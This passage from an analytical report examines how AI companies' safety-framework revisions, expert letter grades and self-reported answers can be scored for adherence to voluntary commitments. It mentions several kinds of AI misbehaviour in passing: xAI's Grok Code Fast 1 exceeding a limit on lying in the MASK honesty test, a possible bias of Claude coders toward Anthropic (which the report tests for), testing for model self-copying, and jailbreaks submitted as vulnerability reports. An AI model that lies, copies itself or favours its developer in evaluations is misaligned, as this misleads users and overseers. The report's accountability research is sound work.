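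The strict rate was no lower after January 2026, when California began requiring developers to justify material changes. It was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones, but eight revisions are too few to isolate the law's effect. A developer can explain at length why it changed a framework without stating what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

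The Seoul signatories had already promised to explain changes in their approach. The text in AGORA allows their approaches to evolve, but says companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of any of xAI's four revisions, one of which made 44 material changes. A lenient coder could count a newly posted framework as a public update, but would still need to find the reasons. Unless xAI gave them somewhere that Zhu missed, it broke the promise even on that reading. The other companies have a better case, because the promise covers changes in approach and does not require a list of every altered commitment.

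### How many promises became weaker

Zhu also recorded the direction of each change. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. It varied widely among revisions with at least ten such changes, from 94% in OpenAI's revision to 38% in Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

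Two choices push the 75% figure up. First, a change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counts as a weakening under the codebook. Excluding these mixed cases reduces the share to 70%. Second, the figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, so it is not the share of all changes that weakened the frameworks. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share to about 48%, but that would be too generous, since an added sentence may promise very little.

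The figure also counts every weakened commitment equally, whether the company removed it or only loosened it. For example, Anthropic's version 3.0 removed a commitment to delete a model's weights in certain security situations, while Microsoft's 2026 revision changed framework reviews from every six months to every twelve. Readers cannot tell from a tally of changes how much protection was lost, or whether the company had good reasons for dropping a promise.

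Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict reading. Zhu compares this with sociological work on organisations that display their formal rules to outsiders while acting differently, but makes no claim about motive. The gap nearly disappears under the lenient reading, at 33% against 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave a strengthening entirely unannounced as a weakening, but they were less likely to make the direction of a change clear when it weakened a commitment. This last result depends on the line between announced and partly announced, where the study's coders disagreed most.

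### Language models as coders

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first pass over all 710 rows. Zhu adjudicated 244 of them individually, then checked 45 of the rest, changed one and accepted the others. Claude models then did all the reliability checks. The table's last column covers only rows where the coder had to choose between "announced", "partly announced" and "silent".

| Comparison | Rows | Alpha: was the change material? | Alpha: was it announced? |
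|---|---|---|---|
| Three new runs of the first model, with one another | 710 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.76–0.80 |
| The same three runs, with the final codes | 710 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind re-coding of disputed rows by the first model, with Zhu's revised codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models, each with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material. They agreed on 93% of the disputed rows, even though alpha for those rows was only 0.43. Alpha was low because almost all of those rows were material, just as kappa was low in the earlier example because the two coders nearly always said yes.

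Agreement on whether a company had announced a change was much weaker. For the two other Claude models, it was below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. With only 33 rows to compare, the margins of error were wide, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 (poor) to 0.8 (good). Most of the models' disagreements with the final codes were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. Raw agreement was 94% when the choice was between silent and not silent.

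These disagreements had a modest effect on the strict rate, which on the 50-row sample was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under the final codes. The lenient rate was less stable. After the three new runs, Zhu re-examined all 249 rows on which any run had differed from the adjudicated codes. That and a further review changed 84 announcement codes from silent to partly announced and reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote.

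The re-examination also limits what can be concluded from one of the improvements. Across all 710 rows, the three runs matched the adjudicated announcement codes with an alpha of 0.69 to 0.71 before it and 0.84 to 0.85 afterwards. But the runs had determined which rows Zhu looked at again, so some increase was likely even if the new codes were no more accurate. Zhu recorded the earlier figure, which lets readers see how much of the agreement came after the re-examination.

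The repeated runs all received the same list of 710 commitments, so they did not test how the text was divided into commitments. In research on election pledges, coders agreed much less about what a party had promised than about whether it had kept the promise. The same could be true of safety frameworks. A second coder who started from the unmarked documents might find 600 commitments or 900, which could change both the silent rates and the share of weakenings.

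Three runs of one model are more like one coder scoring a document three times than three separate coders. High agreement between the runs shows that the model applies the instructions consistently. If it misreads a certain kind of wording, for example by taking "sharpened" to mean "made stricter", it will probably do so in every run. Agreement between different models from one company is better evidence, because it shows that the codebook gives consistent results with more than one model. But these models may have been trained on similar material with similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes.

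Claude might also favour its developer, Anthropic, whose revisions make up 165 of the 392 changes with an account. The results show no obvious favouritism. The strict rate was 62% for Anthropic and 66% for the other companies, and 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 67% for the other companies. These results can't rule out bias, because Anthropic's true figures might be worse. A model from another developer could code the same rows cheaply, though it might have a bias of its own.

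Zhu names the lack of an independent human coder as the study's most serious limitation. Zhu cites earlier research which found that the accuracy of language models as coders varies by task and concluded that researchers should check them against human coders for each new concept. The 50-row package is public, so others could begin that check. Narrowing the margins of error would require a larger sample of announcement codes.

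A language model could reasonably score every item for adherence if a person scored a random sample blind. The grader could then report agreement between the model and the person separately from agreement between runs of the model. If the model and the person usually agreed on visible facts, such as publication dates, but often disagreed on judgements, such as whether safeguards were adequate, people could score the judgement items instead.

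### Scoring a text that keeps changing

Some of the highest scores that Stelling and colleagues gave were for wording that companies have since replaced. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and say so in a footnote, which also explains that version 3 came out too late to include. Zhu's comparison of later versions shows what became of three of the provisions they praised:

| Company | Provision that earned the score | Score | Later version |
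|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements | 100% for frequency of evaluations | Risk reports every three to six months, with no compute trigger |
| Naver | Evaluation every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance | 90% for frequency of evaluations | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards |
| Microsoft | Review of the framework every six months, among other provisions | 90% for describing its governance | Review at least every twelve months |

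Those scores are out of date because they apply to promises that the companies no longer make. Graders should therefore name the version they scored and score the framework again when it changes. A company's name and a year are not enough to identify the version, since Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

A version number may not be enough to identify a framework's text either. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the number. The old text covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, but the new text covered only those that exceeded them. The Seoul commitments cover both, so the new text fell short of the commitments it was meant to fulfil. A grader can find a change like this by saving each file and comparing it with the current one, or by checking The Midas Project's log of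 policy changes, which Gallagher describes.

A grader does not have to re-score a revised framework from scratch. Of the 61 commitments that Zhu traced between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, 56 did not change materially. A grader could keep the scores that depend on those and have two coders redo only the rest. The grader should compare the new version with the full earlier text, not rely on the company's changelog, to avoid missing changes that the changelog leaves out.

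When a developer revises its framework, coders should keep the old version's scores, because conduct has to be judged by the promise in force at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but under its April 2025 revision could release one that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. A release could therefore satisfy the revised rule but break the earlier one. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index called such changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

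xAI's limit on lying in the MASK test, which its model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded, shows what happens if a grader uses only the latest text. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and Zhu found no account of the change. A coder working from the June text would have no number to compare with that model's 71.9%. The August 2025 text and the score based on it should stay in the record, with their dates, next to the score for the new version.

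## Letter grades from panels of experts

A comparison of texts can show that a company weakened a promise, but it takes specialists to judge whether the company's safety work is good. The best-known attempt at this is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The institute asks outside experts to grade AI companies from A+ to F. The first edition came out in December 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. In early December 2026, the institute still listed the fourth among its recent projects, and no later edition seems to have appeared.

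### From evidence sheets to grades

Institute staff choose the companies and the indicators. The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety means readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Staff then collect public documents, test results and press reports, and send each company a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. Staff arrange the evidence by company and indicator in grading sheets. The entry on biological and chemical risks, for example, records that Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7, but has only the words "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's V4.

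Seven outside experts received the sheets on 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for evidence. Each graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise and could add reasons. The sheets included a grading scale based on absolute standards, so every company could in principle earn an A. But the institute set no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much watermarks, for example, should count relative to privacy. Staff converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

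The Future of Life Institute does not state how many reviewers graded each domain, but scores in the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) suggest that a domain grade may reflect the opinions of just two people. The seven scores for risk assessment were 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.0, 0.35 and two zeros. An odd number of reviewers using the institute's scale could not have produced 0.35. Two reviewers could have, with a D- and an F, and two could also have produced all the other scores. Four or six reviewers are also possible.

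In describing its method, the institute also does not say whether reviewers could see each other's grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of their spread.

### The Summer 2026 results

The table sets the results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Score, Summer 2026 | Grade, Summer 2026 | Grade, Winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
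|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | No |

The letter grades make some of these results look more definite than they are. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute evidently rounds down. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, eWeek's headline *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) would have been wrong. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If three reviewers graded a domain, and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C+, its overall score would have risen by about that much. The institute's results section gives OpenAI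 a C+ in one sentence and a C in the table.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have helped them, because answers fill gaps in the evidence and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. When xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, its governance grade fell from D to F and its information sharing grade fell from C to D. But whether a company answered cannot fully explain the results, since Z.ai answered and its governance grade also fell from D to F, and Anthropic came first in Summer 2025 without answering.

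These grades measure adherence only in small part, since just one of the 37 indicators concerns adherence to a voluntary pledge, the Seoul commitments. In the domain of safety frameworks, Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for having none, although Mistral had promised to publish one when it signed in Seoul and DeepSeek never signed. Z.ai also signed and published no framework, but it got a D-. According to the institute, companies without a framework gained marks for having signed relevant commitments, and reviewers also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having dedicated safety teams. A grade of adherence would give no marks for signing alone, because signing only creates the obligation.

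### Averages instead of adjudication

The index and double coding begin alike, with one group of people gathering the evidence and another scoring it. They differ at almost every later step:

| Step | AI Safety Index | Double coding with an adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| What each person scores | A company's record in a whole domain | One indicator at a time |
| Rules | A general grading scale, with weights left to each reviewer | A codebook with a rule for each indicator |
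| Independence | Not stated | Neither coder sees the other's scores |
| Disagreement | Staff average the grades | A third coder decides and gives reasons |
| Published record | Evidence, average grades and selected comments | Evidence, both original scores, agreement and every decision |

Averaging works well for some questions but badly for questions of fact. If one expert gives a company's biological testing a B and another gives it a D, the right grade may well be near a C, since the mean of several independent opinions is usually more accurate than one opinion. But if one reviewer gives a company an A because they think it published a document on time, and another gives it an F because they think it didn't, the average is a C, which implies that the company partly kept its commitment, though neither reviewer thinks so. An adjudicator would resolve the disagreement by checking the publication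 date.

An average also hides disagreement, because two Cs average to the same grade as an A and an F. The reviewers' comments on governance give some of the reasoning for one set of grades. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had disclosed very little about how they treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation either. All three companies got an F, but "insufficient evidence" would have been fairer, because a company can have a whistleblowing policy without publishing it.

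The institute publishes the grading sheets, with links to sources, and the full survey answers, so a reader can see nearly everything the reviewers saw. But each reviewer's weights and grades are secret, so a reader cannot tell how the evidence in a sheet led to a grade.

The hidden weights matter when one item is much more serious than the rest. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that hit a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saw a contradiction between the reported link and Anthropic's first place. But military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If all nine counted equally, going from an A to an F on military use would lower the overall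 score by only 0.07. Readers cannot tell whether reviewers gave it more weight.

### Four editions, four measures

The institute keeps its indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company over time. Anthropic's last three scores were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, which could equally mean that its performance barely changed or that real changes cancelled out changes in the measure.

Changes in the panel are one reason grades can change between editions. A stricter new reviewer can lower every company's grade even if no company behaves differently. Four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served in Summer 2025, when there were six. In Summer 2025 the institute also imported SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, but in 2026 it took only SaferAI's indicators and evidence and left the scoring to the panel.

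The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then 37, and some moved to different categories. In Summer 2025, lobbying was one of five indicators under governance. By 2026, a similar indicator on public policy was one of ten under information sharing. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each category, this topic's share of the overall score fell from a thirtieth to a sixtieth.

The two indicators added in 2026, both in the current harms domain, cover serious safety incidents and military use. Meta's grade in that domain then fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over child safety. The lower grade may not mean that Meta behaved worse, because the previous edition had no indicator for such incidents.

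Rankings are even harder to compare across editions, because a company's rank also depends on the other companies in the index. The index covered six companies in 2024 and added one in each later edition. The institute reported that Meta "improved from 6th to 4th place" in 2026, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. But Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 1.10.

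United Nations University's *AI safety alert* reports that Anthropic led the first edition with a C. Its rise to a C+ by Summer 2025 could reflect better conduct, new questions or new reviewers. The institute could find out how much the grading itself has changed by asking the current panel to regrade a few old evidence sheets without seeing the old grades.

### A rubric and three ways to use it

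Alaga and colleagues give graders more structure than the index does. Their rubric has seven criteria for the quality of a safety framework, each with several indicators, and panels grade each criterion from A to F.

| Group | Criterion | What graders ask |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty, for instance with safety margins? |
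| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| | Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| | External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and audit how the company carries it out? |

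"Adherence" here is a forecast of whether a company will follow its safety framework. A framework that names the people responsible, rewards them for following it and monitors whether they do would earn a good grade for compliance, even if the company broke it a month later. It would be useful to compare these forecasts with coders' scores, since nobody seems to have tested whether companies with better compliance grades keep more of their promises.

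Each grade combines three judgements. A C, for example, means that a framework satisfies the core of the criterion, leaves notable room for improvement, and shows an effort just short of what the stakes require. These judgements can conflict. A small company might put great effort into a framework that still leaves out the essentials, and graders would have to decide for themselves which judgement should determine the grade.

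Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it earned As for everything else. On the index's scale, those two Fs and five As would average 2.86, a B-. They suggest multiplying the grades for the three groups instead, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. Their sample formula also multiplies each group's grade by a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they change every framework's score by the same factor. To make one group count for more, graders would need to use exponents.

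The simplest of the three uses Alaga and colleagues propose is a survey, in which experts grade each criterion and organisers publish the average, ideally with the variance and the experts' reasons. They would prefer more than 20 participants but doubt that enough qualified people could spare the time. The index is closer to this survey than to the other two uses.

A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The experts then receive the combined grades and anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may revise their grades. The organisers may repeat this until the experts agree. Discussion lets an expert who overlooked a published audit correct the mistake, which would otherwise remain in the average. But participants may be swayed by the most prominent expert instead of the best argument, just as a junior coder may defer to a senior one. Organisers can reduce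 this risk by having experts revise their grades in private and by publishing the grades from each round.

In an audit, independent experts apply the rubric with access to confidential information. They can interview staff and watch safety tests. This access helps most with criteria such as empowerment, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a safety team has enough money or can resist pressure from colleagues who want to launch a product. But audits cost more and fail if the company does not cooperate. Auditors would probably also have to sign confidentiality agreements, which would limit what readers could check.

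### One researcher's scores

On AI Lab Watch, a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. He last updated the site in September 2025, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of companies' safety research and adds newer papers.

A single informed grader can apply one standard to every company, whereas the index averages scores from strict and lenient reviewers. But without a second grader, an odd judgement can go unnoticed. The scores also go out of date once the researcher stops updating them, so AI Lab Watch's 5% for Meta doesn't reflect the fuller framework the company has since published.

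### What experts see, and what they share

Expert judgement is most valuable where a yes/no indicator would hide large differences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all reported tests for biological risk, so all five would pass an indicator based only on whether they had run any. But Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment, while xAI got a D-. Anthropic had specialists probe its model, and OpenAI compared its model's laboratory troubleshooting with that of PhD scientists. xAI reported results on sets of test questions and did not assign its model a risk level. One reviewer also found "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of data on whether the model could do AI research.

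A codebook could include an indicator for each of these differences only if its writer had foreseen them, whereas experts can also respond to a weakness that nobody anticipated. For example, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only when its staff were already using it widely. Because the tests took place before public release, OpenAI would have received full marks on a simple indicator, but the tests came too late to warn of dangers during internal use.

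Like coders, experts can share a mistaken view, and averaging their grades does not correct it. Several members of the 2026 panel are known for their concern about catastrophic risk, including David Krueger, who initiated a prominent public statement on AI risk. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge such risks, and the institute observes that Mistral's leaders play them down. Mistral therefore loses marks partly for disagreeing with the people who grade it. The panel can reasonably defend this because Mistral promised in Seoul to assess and manage severe risks. But it would be fairer to grade Mistral on whether it did so than on what its leaders think.

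A halo effect occurs when a general impression of a company influences judgements about unrelated matters. One could arise here because reviewers know the companies' names and give a single grade for many indicators at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all six domains. That could be a halo effect, or these companies may be more careful about most things. Some grades suggest that reviewers did attend to the evidence. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety tests than reviewers had expected, and they gave it a C- for current harms, compared with Meta's D-. Assigning different reviewers to different domains also limits how far one person's impression can spread. The institute could test for a halo effect by asking some reviewers to grade evidence sheets with the companies' names removed, though they would recognise many of the products.

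The organiser is not neutral either. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its staff choose the indicators, the evidence and the panel. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised the statement itself, and no company had promised to sign it. The institute selected reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Encode's Nathan Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. Revanur's connection to Encode is a good reason to publish her grades, though it does not make them unfair.

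The choice of domains also affects the grades. The institute gives existential safety its own domain, and acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address companies' strategies for this risk. No company got more than a D+ in that domain. Without it, Anthropic's overall score would be about 2.9 (a B-), and the top three companies would stay in the same order. An organiser's priorities can therefore make the whole industry look worse without favouring any one company.

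### Objections from the companies graded

Companies that publish their model weights, as Mistral does, can object that the index does not suit them. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, remove its safeguards or change its standing instructions, so indicators on those subjects partly measure a decision to be open. The institute's Summer 2025 advice to Meta suggests it would reply that openness calls for stronger protection, since it urged the company on those grounds to invest more in tamper-resistant safeguards. Both positions have merit for indicators on safeguards. But the objection does not excuse the lack of a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, which a developer of open models can publish as easily as anyone else. Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish weights, and both scored higher than Mistral.

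Chinese companies have a stronger case against their grades. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric", since it rewards self-regulation and disclosure, and companies in China have less reason to regulate themselves where the state already does. It has since added summaries of Chinese rules to the grading sheets and a Beijing-based reviewer, Yi Zeng, to the panel. The summaries don't include instructions for weighing those rules, so one reviewer could still treat a legal duty as a substitute for a voluntary policy while another treats it as irrelevant. The evidence on military use also includes American allegations that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have ties to the Chinese military, which both companies deny. A codebook would need a rule on whether an unproven and disputed allegation may lower a score.

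The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". The institute hopes that companies will compete for better grades, but this can work only if they know what would raise their grades. The institute publishes recommendations for each company, such as a full safety framework for Mistral. Because the grading uses no fixed weights, however, it cannot tell Mistral how much a framework would raise its grade.

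## Company answers and outside tests

Companies take many safety measures that they never describe in public documents. After GuideLight assessed AI companies from public documents in 2026, companies objected that it had missed their internal measures. To judge such an objection, a grader has to learn what the measures are. A grader who can't enter the company can do this only by asking it or by testing its products and procedures from outside.

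### Questions to the White House signatories

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done to keep their promises. *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024) reviews developments point by point, based partly on the companies' answers.

That November, Miller (2024) asked the same seven companies about their safety commitments for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex. Six gave details. Inflection sent a general statement that it was still working on safety evaluations, red-teaming and research "with forethought and integrity".

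Some of these claims were easier for a reader to verify than others. Microsoft said it attached provenance data to images made with DALL-E 3, and anyone with such an image can look for the data. Anthropic said the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, which the institute could contradict if it were false. All the companies also said they had people attack their models before release, but Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, had already pointed out in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that outsiders don't know what the testers look for or what they find.

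Miller noticed that no company's update contained the word "audit". This is weak evidence of anything, because the White House commitments did not require an audit and companies can leave out whatever they like when answering an open-ended question.

Narrow questions work better than open ones, which mostly produced lists of good things the companies had done. The White House text mentions testing whether a model can copy itself, and a reporter for Transformer asked Meta about that one item. A spokesperson replied that Meta did not specifically test for it, but did assess its models' autonomous cyber capabilities, which one could consider a precursor. A coder can score that reply strictly, as not having done the test, or leniently, as having done something close.

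### The election accord

Twenty-seven AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich in February 2024 on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight commitments included detecting and labelling such content, educating voters and being open about their policies. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, rates their progress using three sets of company statements: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website, and replies to a request the centre sent in December 2024. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half posted an update, and twelve answered the centre.

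The centre published the replies it received. It had asked each company to go through the numbered commitments and describe specific actions, and four of the answers show how little that request achieved:

| Company | Date of reply | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 18 December 2024, the day of the request | A pointer to an update it had published in October |
| Arm | 16 January 2025, the deadline | One paragraph on tracing the origin of digital content |
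| Google | 17 January | A link to its earlier update on the election accord, and a long list of actions under the numbered White House commitments |
| Amazon | 28 January | A general statement on responsible AI that does not mention elections |

Two coders could easily score these answers differently. Amazon's statement, which Schrantz (2025) sent, describes invisible watermarks in the company's image and video models. Watermarks are relevant to the accord, so one coder might credit them, but another might object that Amazon never connected them to it. For ElevenLabs, the coders would have to decide whether a linked document is part of the answer.

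Google's list repeats the wording of each White House commitment as a heading, which makes it look easier to score. Under the heading on cybersecurity and insider threats, Google describes its infrastructure, its security teams and an industry coalition, but no measure aimed at insiders. Its sentence on red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security closely follows the promise in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). An answer like this can seem complete while adding little to the original promise.

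Google also described its security organisation to the Brennan Center in the same words it had used with Miller two months earlier. A grader who treated the two inquiries as independent sources would count the same press statement twice.

The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, as its rating names indicate: "met per self-report", partly satisfied per self-report, and "failure to report/no progress". A company that did a great deal but did not report it gets the same last rating as one that did nothing, and both can rank below a company that made only a vague statement. X, for instance, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific mechanism. The centre explains that such general statements contributed to the large number of partial ratings.

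The centre then gave each company its best rating from the three rounds on every commitment. This is fair to a company that left something out of one reply, but it favours companies that reply often. Suppose a coder wrongly accepts a weak answer one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a company's chance of undeserved credit on a commitment rises from 10% with one weak answer to 27% with three.

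The centre marked commitments "not applicable" where a company's products made them irrelevant, a practice worth copying. Arm, which designs processors, therefore did not lose marks for having no policy on deceptive posts.

### Reports on the G7 code of conduct

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more regular inquiry. Since February 2025 it has invited companies to report how their practices compare with the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which came out of the 2023 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The original form had 39 open-ended questions in seven sections. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025.

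Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that filed. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not, although Meta and Mistral had helped to shape the form. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours, so workload seems a poor excuse for a large company. But getting lawyers to approve the answers may take much longer.

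The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, a South Korean preparatory school's at 14 and Anthropic's at 10. Length does not indicate substance here, because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers instead of answering each question separately.

The organisations' answers also differed in scope. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's system. If one company answers a question about risk testing with a corporate policy and another with the results for a single model, no codebook rule can treat the two answers alike without ignoring most of one of them.

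At the launch, the OECD's secretary-general spoke of a commitment to "comparable reporting" (OECD, 2025). After the first round, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* acknowledged that comparability was sometimes limited. Participants asked for structured response options and a shared glossary, both of which would help coders. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a second version of the form for a wider range of organisations. An analysis of reports filed by 1 September 2026 will follow. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete the form, according to IT-Online. A larger and more varied group of companies will not by itself make the leading developers' answers easier to compare.

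The reports are still the companies' own accounts, and Bogen and colleagues say the framework needs stronger verification, among other improvements. Graders can best use the reports as dated statements that later evidence can contradict.

### Treating silence

A company that has kept its promises has more reason to answer than one that has broken them, so an average taken only from the answers is likely to be too high. The error could be large for the Brennan Center's request, to which twelve companies replied and fifteen did not. Suppose that nine of the twelve, or 75%, had kept a given commitment. The share among all 27 companies would be 33% if every silent company had broken it and 89% if every silent company had kept it.

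The answers to Warner's letter left much less uncertainty. About 23 companies replied, so if 17 of them had kept the commitment, the share of all the companies he wrote to that had kept it would be between 63% and 78%. Companies may find it harder to ignore the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee than a research institute. A grader without that authority could ask a legislator to send the questions.

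Studies of the OECD reports have the same weakness. Bogen and colleagues note that two earlier studies covered only organisations that had chosen to take part. They therefore also sought respondents from organisations that had not filed reports, and received 110 responses to their survey. This was a sensible correction, but the survey's respondents also chose to take part.

Companies may also fail to reply on time for innocent reasons. The Brennan Center's request gave its deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but January 16th was a Thursday, and Arm had to ask which day it meant. Amazon blamed its delay on staff absences. A grader who stopped accepting replies at the deadline would have recorded both Amazon and Google as refusing. A company may also leave one inquiry unanswered and respond to another. Mistral did not reply to the AI Safety Index survey but defended itself to a reporter after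 coming last, as The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports.

The grader should therefore log the date and recipient of each request and the number of reminders, and distinguish an explicit refusal from no reply and from a reply that avoids the question. None of these is a broken promise unless the company promised to answer. The election accord comes close to such a promise because it included a pledge of transparency to the public. Silence counts against a company on that commitment if the company has also published nothing elsewhere, but it is not evidence about the other seven commitments.

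If a company refuses to answer questions about a promise it can keep in private, the item stays at "insufficient evidence". Leaving such items out of the average can reward selective answers. A company that kept six of ten private promises scores 60% if it answers every question honestly, but 100% if it answers only about the six. Counting unanswered items as failures, much as Wang and colleagues gave zeros for undisclosed practices, brings the score back to 60% but also penalises companies with good reasons for secrecy.

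Participants in the OECD scheme had this sort of incentive in mind when they objected to any ranking of their reports. They said rankings could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. They have an interest in avoiding scores, but the calculation supports their concern. A grader can address it by publishing both figures. The selective company would then show a range from 60% to 100% and the candid one a single 60%, so readers would be unlikely to mistake the selective company's record for the better one.

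### The vulnerability-reporting test

In February 2024, one researcher, acting in a personal capacity, tried something more direct. He or she looked up how outsiders could report problems to the fifteen companies that had by then signed the White House commitments, and sent in test reports to see whether the procedures worked. The test covered ordinary security flaws and "model vulnerabilities", such as a jailbreak or a way to extract private data. Each company received a score out of 20, with separate scores for Google and Google DeepMind:

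| Score out of 20 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, Nvidia |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 12 to 16 | Inflection (16), Meta (14), Anthropic (13), Cohere (12), OpenAI (12) |
| 4 to 9 | Salesforce (9), Adobe (6), Amazon (6), IBM (5), Palantir (5), Scale AI (4) |
| 1 | Stability AI |

A company could have scored 17 just by listing a contact address and answering the messages sent to it. Twelve of the sixteen entries scored lower. Companies handled security flaws much better than model vulnerabilities, and those that used one procedure for both did better than the rest. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies could make contact details easy to find.

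Documents alone could not have shown this. The British government, which had gathered safety policies from several of the same companies in 2023, described good practice as a reporting process that was public and worked effectively. A coder can confirm from a company's website that it lists an address for reports, but must send a message and get a reply to confirm that anyone reads them.

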